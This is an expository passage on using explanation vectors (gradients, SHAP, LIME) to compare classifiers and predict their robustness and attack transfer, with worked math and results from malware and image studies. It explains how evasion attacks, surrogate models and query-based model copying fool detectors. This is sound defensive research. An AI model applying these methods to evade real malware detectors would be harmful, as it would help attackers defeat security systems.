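# Comparing Classifiers by Their Explanations to Predict Their Security

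## Explanation vectors, attacks and transfer: the basic concepts

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it may label an Android app as malware or harmless, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. An explanation method gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a permission the app requests, a number for its influence on a single decision. Researchers built these methods so that people could check individual decisions. The numbers from many inputs can also be used to compare two models trained for the same task, which may be useful in security.

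Suppose two malware detectors have the same accuracy on test data. Can a buyer work out from their explanations which one is easier to attack, or whether a single attack will fool both?

Accuracy doesn't answer either question. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a simpler and a more complex version with similar test accuracy. Wherever they could attack a model through its gradients, the more complex version was easier to fool.

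Test accuracy can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) compared two classifiers that separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on its test data. The second, trained after many words that would not generalise had been removed, scored 88.6%. On newly collected web pages, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Explanations showed that this happened because the first model relied on words like "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them in the atheism class. People with no background in machine learning mostly picked the better model once they saw the explanations side by side. This result is encouraging, but the study did not test the classifiers against an adversary who alters inputs on purpose, which is a different problem from handling new web pages.

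### From a score to an explanation vector

Most classifiers compute a numerical score and then convert it to a label. For an input with $d$ features, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, the score is $f(x)$, and a malware detector flags the app if $f(x)\ge 0$. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) studies Drebin, an Android malware detector with more than a million features. Each feature is 1 if a certain string (a permission, a system call, a network address) occurs in the app and 0 otherwise. Drebin's score is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with one weight per feature and a constant $b$.

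The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Its $i$-th entry is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ increases slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector $w$ at every input, while the gradient of a neural network changes from one input to the next.

An explanation vector is a list $r=(r_1,\dots,r_d)$ with one relevance value per feature, for one input and one model. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) use this general definition in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. The term comes from Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, who meant something narrower by it. For two classes, their explanation vector is the gradient of the model's probability $p$ for the positive class:

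$$\eta_p(x_0)=\nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

One experiment changed small images of the digits 2 and 8 in equal steps, moving each image along its explanation vector towards the other class. Several 2s turned into 8s, but some digits never reached the other class. In hindsight, this is close to a method of attack, because the vector that explains a decision also gives a direction in which to reverse it.

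Baehrens and colleagues also asked whether different models get different explanations. They do, by definition, when the explanation is the model's own gradient. But for classifiers that output only labels, the team fitted a stand-in model to the labels and used its gradient instead. Two classifiers that agree on every label then get the same explanation, so comparing these explanations can't reveal any difference that isn't already in the labels.

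### How the main methods compute relevance

Three methods work directly from the gradient:

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\text{Gradient*Input}_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The plain Gradient can give high relevance to a permission that the app doesn't request. Gradient\*Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so absent features get zero relevance. This suits data like Drebin's, where nearly all entries are zero.

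*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method needs a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The paper motivates it with the one-variable function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, using baseline 0 and input 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 and is flat after $x=1$. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore 0, so Gradient and Gradient\*Input both assign the model's only feature a relevance of 0. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, multiplies by 2, the distance from baseline to input, and gets 1, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. The relevance values always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

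Another of their requirements, implementation invariance, matters more for comparing models. It requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation, however they are implemented. Methods that break this rule (the paper names DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) can report a difference between two models that behave identically. Integrated Gradients and the plain Gradient both satisfy it. The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the unique method of its kind, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples to that argument and supply new sets of axioms under which the method is unique.

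For a linear model most of these distinctions vanish. The partial derivative is the constant $w_i$ at every point of the path, so with a zero baseline

$$\text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x)=(x_i-0)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha=w_i x_i=\text{Gradient*Input}_i(x).$$

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradient, only the ability to query the model. It first cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. Then it makes thousands of copies with random pieces switched off, asks the model to score each copy, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the answers by minimising

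$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of pieces still switched on, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy moves away from the original. The user caps the number of pieces with non-zero coefficients (ten in many of the paper's experiments), and those coefficients are the explanation. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same model can give somewhat different vectors.

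SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the features in the set $F$ and the payout is the model's output. Let $f(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The relevance of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could become known:

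$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Computing SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation, so Kernel SHAP estimates them with a regression like LIME's but with a specific weighting of the copies. One of the properties that define SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency, compares two models. If feature $i$ adds at least as much to the output of model $f'$ as to that of model $f$, whichever other features are present, then its relevance in $f'$ must not be lower. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee consistency, so a larger LIME value does not necessarily mean that a model relies more on the feature. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, which is the same as Integrated Gradients with the average input as the baseline instead of zero.

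### Measuring how similar two explanations are

Take two linear detectors, A and B, and an app that has all five of their features, so that every $x_i$ is 1. Let the Gradient\*Input vectors be

$$r_A=(5,\,4,\,-3,\,2,\,1),\qquad r_B=(4,\,-5,\,-2,\,1,\,3).$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(r_A,r_B)=\frac{r_A\cdot r_B}{\|r_A\|\,\|r_B\|}=\frac{20-20+6+2+3}{\sqrt{55}\,\sqrt{55}}=0.2$$

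Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features in two explanation vectors. It equals $1-6\sum_i D_i^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of each vector's $k$ largest features, by absolute value, that are also among the other's $k$ largest. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that also move the score in the same direction in both models.

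| Measure | Value for A and B |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.20 |
| Rank correlation, ranking by absolute value | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation, ranking by signed value | 0.30 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.33 |

The two detectors look anything from identical to nearly unrelated, depending on the measure. The measures disagree because of feature 2, which both models weigh heavily but in opposite directions. A treats it as evidence of malware, and B treats it as evidence that the app is benign. Top-2 overlap misses this difference, which matters a great deal to an attacker because adding feature 2 to an app that lacks it helps evade B but makes A more likely to flag the app.

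Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) designed the overlap and sign measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* to compare different explanation methods on one model. They focused on top features, order and sign because 24 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed said that raw relevance values from different methods are not directly comparable. That objection is much weaker when the method stays fixed and the model changes, so cosine similarity becomes a reasonable choice.

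A single input proves little, so the usual step is to average. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, define the dissimilarity of models $f_a$ and $f_b$ as

$$\mathcal{D}(f_a,f_b)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}d\big(\phi(f_a,x),\,\phi(f_b,x)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the explanation method, $d$ is a distance between vectors, and $X$ contains only inputs to which both models give the same label. The restriction is there because relevance values refer to the predicted class; without it, the formula would compare reasons for "malware" with reasons for "harmless". In their experiments, as in the toy example, Euclidean distances and top-$k$ measures usually gave very different pictures of the same set of models. (How far explanations also vary with the method and with retraining is a large topic in itself.)

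### Evasion attacks, budgets and transfer

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, without altering the training data. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the $x$ with the lowest score $f(x)$ subject to $d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$. They minimise the score instead of stopping just below the threshold because a defender could block a marginal attack by adjusting the threshold slightly.

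The limit $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget, often written $\varepsilon$. The choice of distance depends on the application. In images, attackers often make a tiny change to every pixel, which an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget permits. An $L_1$ budget favours large changes to a few features, which is how malware authors modify their programs. Removing a feature can also break the program, so Melis and colleagues restrict their attacks to adding features.

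Which of two detectors is easier to attack can depend on how the attacker's budget is measured. Suppose that features can take any value and that an attacker has a budget of $\varepsilon=1$ against detector A. Under $L_\infty$, every feature can move by 1, and the score falls by $5+4+3+2+1=15$. Under $L_2$ it falls by $\sqrt{55}\approx 7.4$, and under $L_1$, where the best attack changes only feature 1, it falls by 5. A detector with five weights of size 3 would also lose 15 under $L_\infty$ but only 3 under $L_1$. This is why evenness, the degree to which a model spreads relevance over many features, has drawn attention in malware detection.

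An attacker often can't see inside the model they want to fool, so they compute the attack on their own source model (also called a surrogate or substitute) and then try it on the target model. The transfer rate is the share of attacks computed on the source that also fool the target. Demontis and colleagues instead measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered input, which is continuous. From this they derive that transfer depends in part on gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients.

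A transfer rate depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) tests transfer on 200 images that both source and target classify correctly, so the target's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. The rate can still be computed over all attempts or only over those that fool the source. For example, if attacks on 200 such images fool the source 160 times, and 60 of those also fool the target, the rate is 30% by the first method and 37.5% by the second.

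Transfer rates also vary from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). They vary between inputs too, which an average doesn't show. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes trying each attack on 100 target models, all with the same architecture and training data as the source. A few starting inputs gave attacks that fooled most targets, but for the majority, the expected transfer was low or negligible.

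### Robust, alike or copied

The buyer's question has two parts: predicting whether a model is robust, and predicting whether two models share a weakness. People often mix these up with a third question, whether someone made one model by copying the other.

Robustness is a property of a single model under a stated attack budget, and explanation similarity is a poor predictor of it. Detector A gives the app above a score of 5 with $b=-4$ and 1 with $b=-8$, so both versions flag it. Their gradient-based explanations are identical because none of them contains $b$, so every similarity measure is at its maximum. Yet an attacker needs an $L_2$ change of about 0.67 to evade the first version and only 0.13 to evade the second.

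Whether two models share a weakness depends on which one the attack was built against. With a budget of 0.3, the best attack on either version is the same altered app, which fools the version with $b=-8$ but not the other. The attack therefore transfers in only one direction, while cosine similarity is the same in both. A symmetric measure can't predict both transfer rates when they differ, at least without some information about each model's robustness.

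Whether a model is a copy depends on how it was trained. Biggio and colleagues already describe the basic method, which is to send samples to the target, record its labels, and train a source model on them. Copies tend to inherit the target's weaknesses. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), attacks transfer more often as the source model learns the target's decision boundary more accurately. With 800 queries to each service, the attacks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) made commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs, respectively.

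However, an attack that transfers between two models doesn't prove that one was copied from the other. The same 2016 paper notes that attacks often transfer between models with different architectures or training sets, provided both learned the same task. Someone who suspects theft therefore has to show that the two models resemble each other more closely than independently trained models do.

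## Why aligned gradients make two classifiers fall to the same attack

An attack computed on one classifier moves the input in a particular direction. It works on another classifier only to the extent that the same move also lowers that classifier's score. For linear models, a short calculation gives the exact drop in score, and the result explains much of what researchers have measured on more complicated models.

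### The linear case

Let the source model score an input as $f_s(x)=w_s\cdot x+b_s$ and the target model as $f_t(x)=w_t\cdot x+b_t$. An attacker wants a piece of malware to get a low score and may change its features by a vector $\delta$ of $L_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker can see only the source, whose score changes by $w_s\cdot\delta$. The score drops most when $\delta$ points directly against $w_s$:

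$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\frac{w_s}{\|w_s\|}$$

The same $\delta$ changes the target's score by

$$w_t\cdot\delta=-\varepsilon\,\frac{w_s\cdot w_t}{\|w_s\|}=-\varepsilon\,\|w_t\|\cos(w_s,w_t).$$

An attacker who could see the target would have used $w_t$ instead and lowered the score by $\varepsilon\|w_t\|$. So the cosine between the two weight vectors is the fraction of this reduction that the transferred attack achieves.

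If $w_s=(3,1)$ and $w_t=(1,3)$, both have length $\sqrt{10}$ and their dot product is 6, so their cosine is 0.6. With $\varepsilon=1$, a direct attack lowers the target's score by 3.16, and the transferred attack lowers it by 1.90, 60% as much.

The cosine also determines how much extra budget a transferred attack needs. A direct attack must cover the distance from the input to the target's decision boundary, $f_t(x)/\|w_t\|$, while a transferred attack must cover that distance divided by the cosine, which is 1.67 times as much in this example. If the cosine is zero, no budget is large enough, and if it is negative, the attack makes the target more confident that the file is malware. Success depends on both the cosine and the distance, but comparing gradients gives only the cosine.

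A cosine of 0.6 is high for data with many features, because two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero. For a digit image of 784 pixels, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.04.

### The measure has to match the attack

The 60% figure holds only for an $L_2$ budget. If the attacker may instead change every feature by up to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget, the best attack on $w_s=(3,1)$ lowers both features by 1, because both weights are positive. The same attack is best against $w_t=(1,3)$, so it keeps 100% of its effect. With an $L_1$ budget of 1, the attacker lowers only the first feature, which has the larger weight in the source. This lowers the target's score by 1, whereas a direct attack would lower it by 3, so the attack keeps a third of its effect.

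Each budget thus has its own measure of similarity:

- For $L_2$ it is the cosine.
- For $L_\infty$ it is sign agreement, weighted by how much each feature matters to the target: $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(w_{s,i})\,w_{t,i}\,/\,\sum_i|w_{t,i}|$.
- For $L_1$ it is the target's weight on the source's top feature, divided by the target's largest weight. The result is negative if the two models give that feature opposite signs.

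Detectors A and B from the previous section, with weights $(5,4,-3,2,1)$ and $(4,-5,-2,1,3)$, show how much these can differ if their features can take any value.

| Budget | $(3,1)$ to $(1,3)$ | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| $L_\infty$ | 100% | 33% | 47% |
| $L_1$ | 33% | 80% | −80% |

Under an $L_1$ budget, an attack on A transfers to B very well, but an attack on B moves A's score in the wrong direction. The cosine of 0.2 predicts neither result, and the top-2 overlap of 1.00 is misleading for attacks transferred from B to A. Only the $L_2$ measure is symmetric, so for the other budgets one has to specify which model is the source.

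The explanation method also has to cover the features that the attack can change. An attacker who only adds features to malware can change only those the app lacks. Gradient\*Input gives all of these features zero relevance in that app's explanation, while the plain Gradient does cover them.

Something similar may happen with deep networks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that different attacks transfer in different patterns across the same pool of detectors, and suggests that the attacks exploit different forms of alignment between source and target.

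### Nonlinear models

A neural network has no single weight vector, but close to a given input it behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are its gradient. The usual derivation works with the loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the true label $y$. The attacker tries to raise it. To first order, a change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by $\delta\cdot\nabla\ell_t(x)$. If the attacker takes an $L_2$ step along the source's loss gradient, the target's loss rises by

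$$\Delta\ell_t\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell_t(x)\|\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell_s(x),\nabla\ell_t(x)\big).$$

This is the linear formula with gradients in place of weights, and the cosine in it is gradient alignment. For a two-class model with any of the usual losses, the loss gradient is the score gradient multiplied by a number that has the same sign for both models. Gradient alignment therefore equals the cosine similarity of the two models' plain Gradient explanations. This is the most direct reason to expect explanations to provide some information about shared weaknesses. This reasoning doesn't automatically extend to Integrated Gradients, LIME or SHAP, whose values also depend on the feature values or the model's behaviour further from the input.

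The approximation fails when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose the target's gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. The formula is then off by at most $\tfrac12L\varepsilon^2$, and it is sure to get even the direction of the effect right only while

$$\varepsilon<\frac{2\,\|\nabla\ell_t\|\cos(\nabla\ell_s,\nabla\ell_t)}{L}.$$

So curvature and large budgets both make the formula less reliable, and they do so sooner when alignment is low. $L$ is zero for linear models and small for strongly smoothed ones, so the formula can hold for large changes too.

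Ordinary image classifiers are not smooth in this sense. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, compared each model's gradient at an image with its gradients at copies in which every pixel had moved at random by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The average cosine was 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B, two standard networks. Their attacks had a budget of 16/255, so the gradient at the original image describes only the very start of the attack. (Three adversarially trained models scored 0.98 or more.)

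In the same paper, Jiang and Chen directly tested how much this matters. They ran a ten-step attack with and without random resizing and padding of the image at each step, and checked whether changes in alignment could identify the images on which the resizing and padding determined whether the attack succeeded. They used the alignment of gradient signs, which suits their $L_\infty$ attack. Alignment measured at the original image identified these images for none of the eight source–target pairs, while alignment averaged over the ten steps did so for all eight, though only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.22, or about 5% of the variance. Alignment at the starting point may still help predict averages over many images, but it is a poor predictor of what a long attack will do to a single image.

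### What Demontis and colleagues measured

The idea of predicting transfer from this formula goes back to Demontis and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that models with transferable attacks tend to have aligned gradients, and the formula gave a reason. The analysis names three factors:

- The target's vulnerability, which is the size of its loss gradient. A large gradient means that any well-aimed change does more damage.
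- Gradient alignment between source and target.
- The source's complexity, which they measure by how much its loss at the attacked point varies when they retrain it on a fresh sample of data. If the loss surface shifts with every retraining, an attack tuned to one version of it may miss the target.

The digits experiment used 5,900 images of 8s and 9s to train the target and 5,900 different ones to train the source, without sending the target any queries. It was repeated ten times. The sources were linear support vector machines (SVMs, which place the boundary as far as possible from the training points), SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. Each had a version with weak regularisation and one with strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple. The malware experiment used the 5,000 most informative Drebin features and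 let the attacker add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps.

Ten sources and ten targets give 100 pairs. The table shows the Pearson correlation between gradient alignment and each of two outcomes. The first is the similarity between the change computed on the source and the change a direct attack on the target would make. The second is the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under the direct attack.

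| Data | Similarity of the two changes | Transferred error ÷ direct error |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Drebin malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The correlation of 0.99 is almost guaranteed, because the attack on a linear model under an $L_2$ budget is the rescaled gradient. The correlations with error, which are the ones that matter for security, are still high. The weaker result for malware may partly come from the kind of mismatch described above, since the attacker adds a few whole features, which is an $L_1$ attack, while alignment is a cosine.

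Regularisation strongly affected how well attacks transferred. With a budget of 2 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), attacks computed on the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 69% across all targets, compared with 22% for attacks computed on the weakly regularised one. A weakly regularised model fits accidents of its training sample, and these affect its gradient. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images had an average alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. Two models of the same type, with the same settings and about the same accuracy, can therefore have nearly unrelated gradients.

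These two SVMs also show why alignment alone can't predict a transfer rate. Their alignment was about a third, whichever one served as the source. Yet with a budget of 2, attacks computed on the strongly regularised SVM caused 80% error on the weakly regularised one, while attacks in the other direction caused 11%. The linear formula accounts for this quite well. Under the formula, a transferred attack of size 2 at a cosine of a third has the same effect as a direct attack of size 0.7. A direct attack of size 1 causes 96% error on the weakly regularised SVM but only 19% on the strongly regularised one, whose boundary is further from most images.

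Gradient size corrects for this only between models of the same type. Among the digit classifiers, the weakly regularised logistic model had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool. Someone comparing the vulnerability of a neural network and an SVM would need to attack each of them directly.

Random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, have no useful gradient, so alignment with them is undefined. Demontis and colleagues attacked them with changes computed on the other models. On digits, the changes from most of these models produced an error of around 50% with a budget of just 1. In one tree, the decision between 8 and 9 depended on whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. An $L_2$ attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross some threshold like this on every path through a tree. On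 malware, where the attacker could change only a few features, the forests were far more robust than most other targets.

### Evidence that alignment is a cause, and why low transfer can mislead

A correlation across model pairs doesn't establish whether gradient alignment causes attacks to transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) tested this by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the gradients of two models apart. It reports that attacks that fooled one model could then be prevented from fooling the other. This supports the view that alignment causes transfer, at least for models trained to differ.

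How strongly attacks transfer in an experiment also depends on how well the source model fits the data. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) compared simulated quantum and ordinary classifiers that detect attacks on power grids. With a poorly fitted source, attacks between a neural network and a quantum classifier transferred more than four times as strongly in one direction as in the other. The difference disappeared when the source was properly fitted, so it came from the experimental set-up rather than from a difference between quantum and ordinary models.

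The power-grid study also shows that a classifier can withstand a transferred attack without being robust. One quantum classifier scored 0.56 on macro-averaged F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally. A transferred attack lowered the score only to 0.52, but an attack computed on the classifier itself lowered it to 0.01. The deepfake study likewise notes that a low transfer rate against its detectors may only mean that the source was a poor match for the target.

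### Choosing models that don't share gradients

If models with aligned gradients fall to the same attack, a defender might keep a few unaligned ones in reserve. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when this helps. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of some type that perform almost as well as the best one, for instance within 1–3% of its accuracy. These models can still rely on quite different features.

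Their Theorem 5.1 covers linear models $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with labels $y=\pm1$. It assumes a loss $\phi$ that strictly decreases as the margin $y\,(w\cdot x)$ grows; the margin is positive when the model is right. The attacker moves all $n$ inputs by an $L_2$ distance $\eta$ in the direction that is worst for the best model, $\hat w$. The average loss of any other model $w$ on the attacked data is then

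$$\hat L_{S'}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\eta\,\|w\|\cos(w,\hat w)\big).$$

The proof just repeats the calculation from the start of this section, substituting the attacked input $x_i-\eta\,y_i\,\hat w/\|\hat w\|$ into the margin. The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, which is proportional to the cosine between $w$ and $\hat w$. With the exponential loss $\phi(m)=e^{-m}$ and weight vectors of length 1, the attack multiplies a model's loss by $e^{\eta\cos(w,\hat w)}$. For $\eta=1$, this factor is 2.7 for the attacked model, 1.8 for a model with cosine 0.6, and 1 (no damage) for a model whose weight vector is at a right angle to $\hat w$.

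This result concerns how much the loss grows, so a model with a lower cosine can still do worse under attack if its margins were small to start with. A further corollary shows that the less aligned of two models always ends up with the lower loss once the attack is strong enough. The theorem also shows that variety among models with parallel boundaries is worthless, because they have a cosine of 1 and switching between them doesn't change the direction of the attack that works.

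Decision trees have no weight vectors, so Hsu and colleagues count disagreements instead. Let $H$ be the share of attacked inputs on which a model $f$ and the attacked model $\hat f$ give different labels. For any pair of classifiers, the error rates on the attacked inputs can differ by at most $H$. A replacement that nearly always agrees with the original on these inputs must therefore share nearly all of its mistakes.

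To test this, they listed every small decision tree in the Rashomon set for several datasets, including COMPAS, which is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They attacked the best tree with every permitted change that fooled it, then ran the other trees on the attacked data. Trees that had disagreed more with the best tree on the original data were clearly more accurate on the attacked data. This is useful because a defender can measure disagreement before any attack. But the test compared predictions, not explanations, so it only indirectly supports choosing reserve models by their explanation vectors.

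A defender with such a set can respond to an attack by switching models without retraining. This protects against reuse of the old attack, but less against an attacker who gets access to the replacement and computes a new attack, since each tree is still fragile on its own. An attacker could also target several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues consider this difficult because it takes a lot of computation and a single change that fools many different trees may not exist.

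Variety also reduces privacy. The same team trained trees on 100 records, released up to 200 of them, and used the released trees to reconstruct the records. The reconstruction was more accurate when they released the trees that differed most from each other than when they released trees similar to the best one. It therefore makes sense to keep a varied set of models but not to publish it.

### Counterfactual explanations are already attacks

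The explanations so far assign numbers to features. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a changed version of the input that would have got a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had asked for less money". In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) generate these with CADEX, an evasion attack with some added constraints.

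CADEX takes the gradient of the loss between the model's decision and the desired one. It then changes only the few features with the largest gradients, step by step, until the decision flips. Users can forbid changes that make no sense as advice, such as getting younger. To get several explanations for one person, CADEX skips the top feature, then the top two, and so on.

Moore and colleagues trained a neural network with 15 hidden neurons on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, keeping a fifth of them for validation. For one rejected woman of 27, CADEX found that a longer employment history and a loan for a used car instead of a new one would have changed the network's decision. Another counterfactual included changing her sex to male. CADEX could produce one with that change for every woman the network rejected, which is how they discovered that the network was biased.

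They then tested the case where the bank actually used a random forest. They trained one with 100 trees on the same data and tried the network's counterfactuals on it, counting only applicants on whom the two models agreed. Over 100 repetitions, 86.1% of the counterfactuals also changed the forest's decision. At least one counterfactual worked for 95.2% of applicants, and at least two worked for 87.6%.

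CADEX's changes transfer for the same reason as any other attack. The difference between the original and the changed input is a vector $\delta$ that follows the source's gradient, and it affects a second model to the extent that the model responds to the same features in the same direction. CADEX stops as soon as the network's decision flips, which should make transfer harder, because the change may be too small to flip a model that responds less strongly. It probably helps that both models were trained on the same applicants, and that many of the features are categories, which can only change in whole steps and so may carry the input well past the boundary. The 86.1% is also hard to judge because Moore and colleagues didn't report how often random changes of the same size flip the forest's decision, which could be fairly often for applicants close to its boundary.

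For anyone comparing models, the check of CADEX against SHAP may be the more important result. In over 93% of cases, at least one feature that CADEX changed to flip the network's decision had a SHAP value of exactly zero for that applicant. Two models could therefore have very similar SHAP vectors that omit some of the features an attacker would change.

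## Image and malware classifiers that rely on shortcuts

Cosines and transfer rates reduce the comparison of two models to a single number. Explanation vectors can also show which feature the models use differently, which is sometimes more useful because a defender then knows what to test. The clearest cases involve shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but aren't part of what the label means, like the word "Posting" in the texts about atheism. An attacker who knows a model's shortcut may need to change only that feature to fool it.

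Researchers often call this reliance on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, and that stopped answering when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

### Two ways to recognise a horse

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image in one long vector and passes it to a linear SVM. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The results below are given as average precision,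 which is high when a classifier scores images that contain the object above images that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

On horses there is almost nothing to choose between them. To find out what each model relied on, the team computed relevance maps, which are explanation vectors drawn as images. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it receives the same share of $j$'s relevance:

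$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The deep network's relevance was on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the benchmark.

The maps alone don't prove that the models differ, because layer-wise relevance propagation can give different maps for models that compute the same function, and the team had to use different propagation rules for the two designs. So they edited the tag out of a photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. In a follow-up by largely the same team, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019)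 pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The Fisher vector classifier detected a horse in the edited picture but not in the original.

These edits cover only a few images. The follow-up also split all the horse photographs in the test set by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged photographs than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison covers more data but is weaker evidence, because tagged photographs may differ from the others in other ways. Hurdles show how such a comparison can mislead. Both models did better on photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps had relevance on the hurdles themselves. The network's maps had relevance on the horses, which were photographed from the front in mid-jump.

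The other studies in this section follow the same procedure, though not all of them complete it:

1. Find a feature that has high relevance for one model and low relevance for the other.
2. State the failure that this predicts. The Fisher vector classifier should miss some horses without a tag and report horses where there is only a tag.
3. Change that feature and nothing else, and measure the effect on both models.

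Both models have to go through the last step because an edit can damage any classifier, for example by leaving a visible smudge. If $F$ is the edit and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two models' scores, the quantity of interest is

$$\big[f_1(F(x))-f_1(x)\big]-\big[f_2(F(x))-f_2(x)\big],$$

averaged over many inputs. If it is close to zero, either neither model relies on the feature or both do, and the two brackets have to be read separately to tell which.

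### Sorting relevance maps automatically

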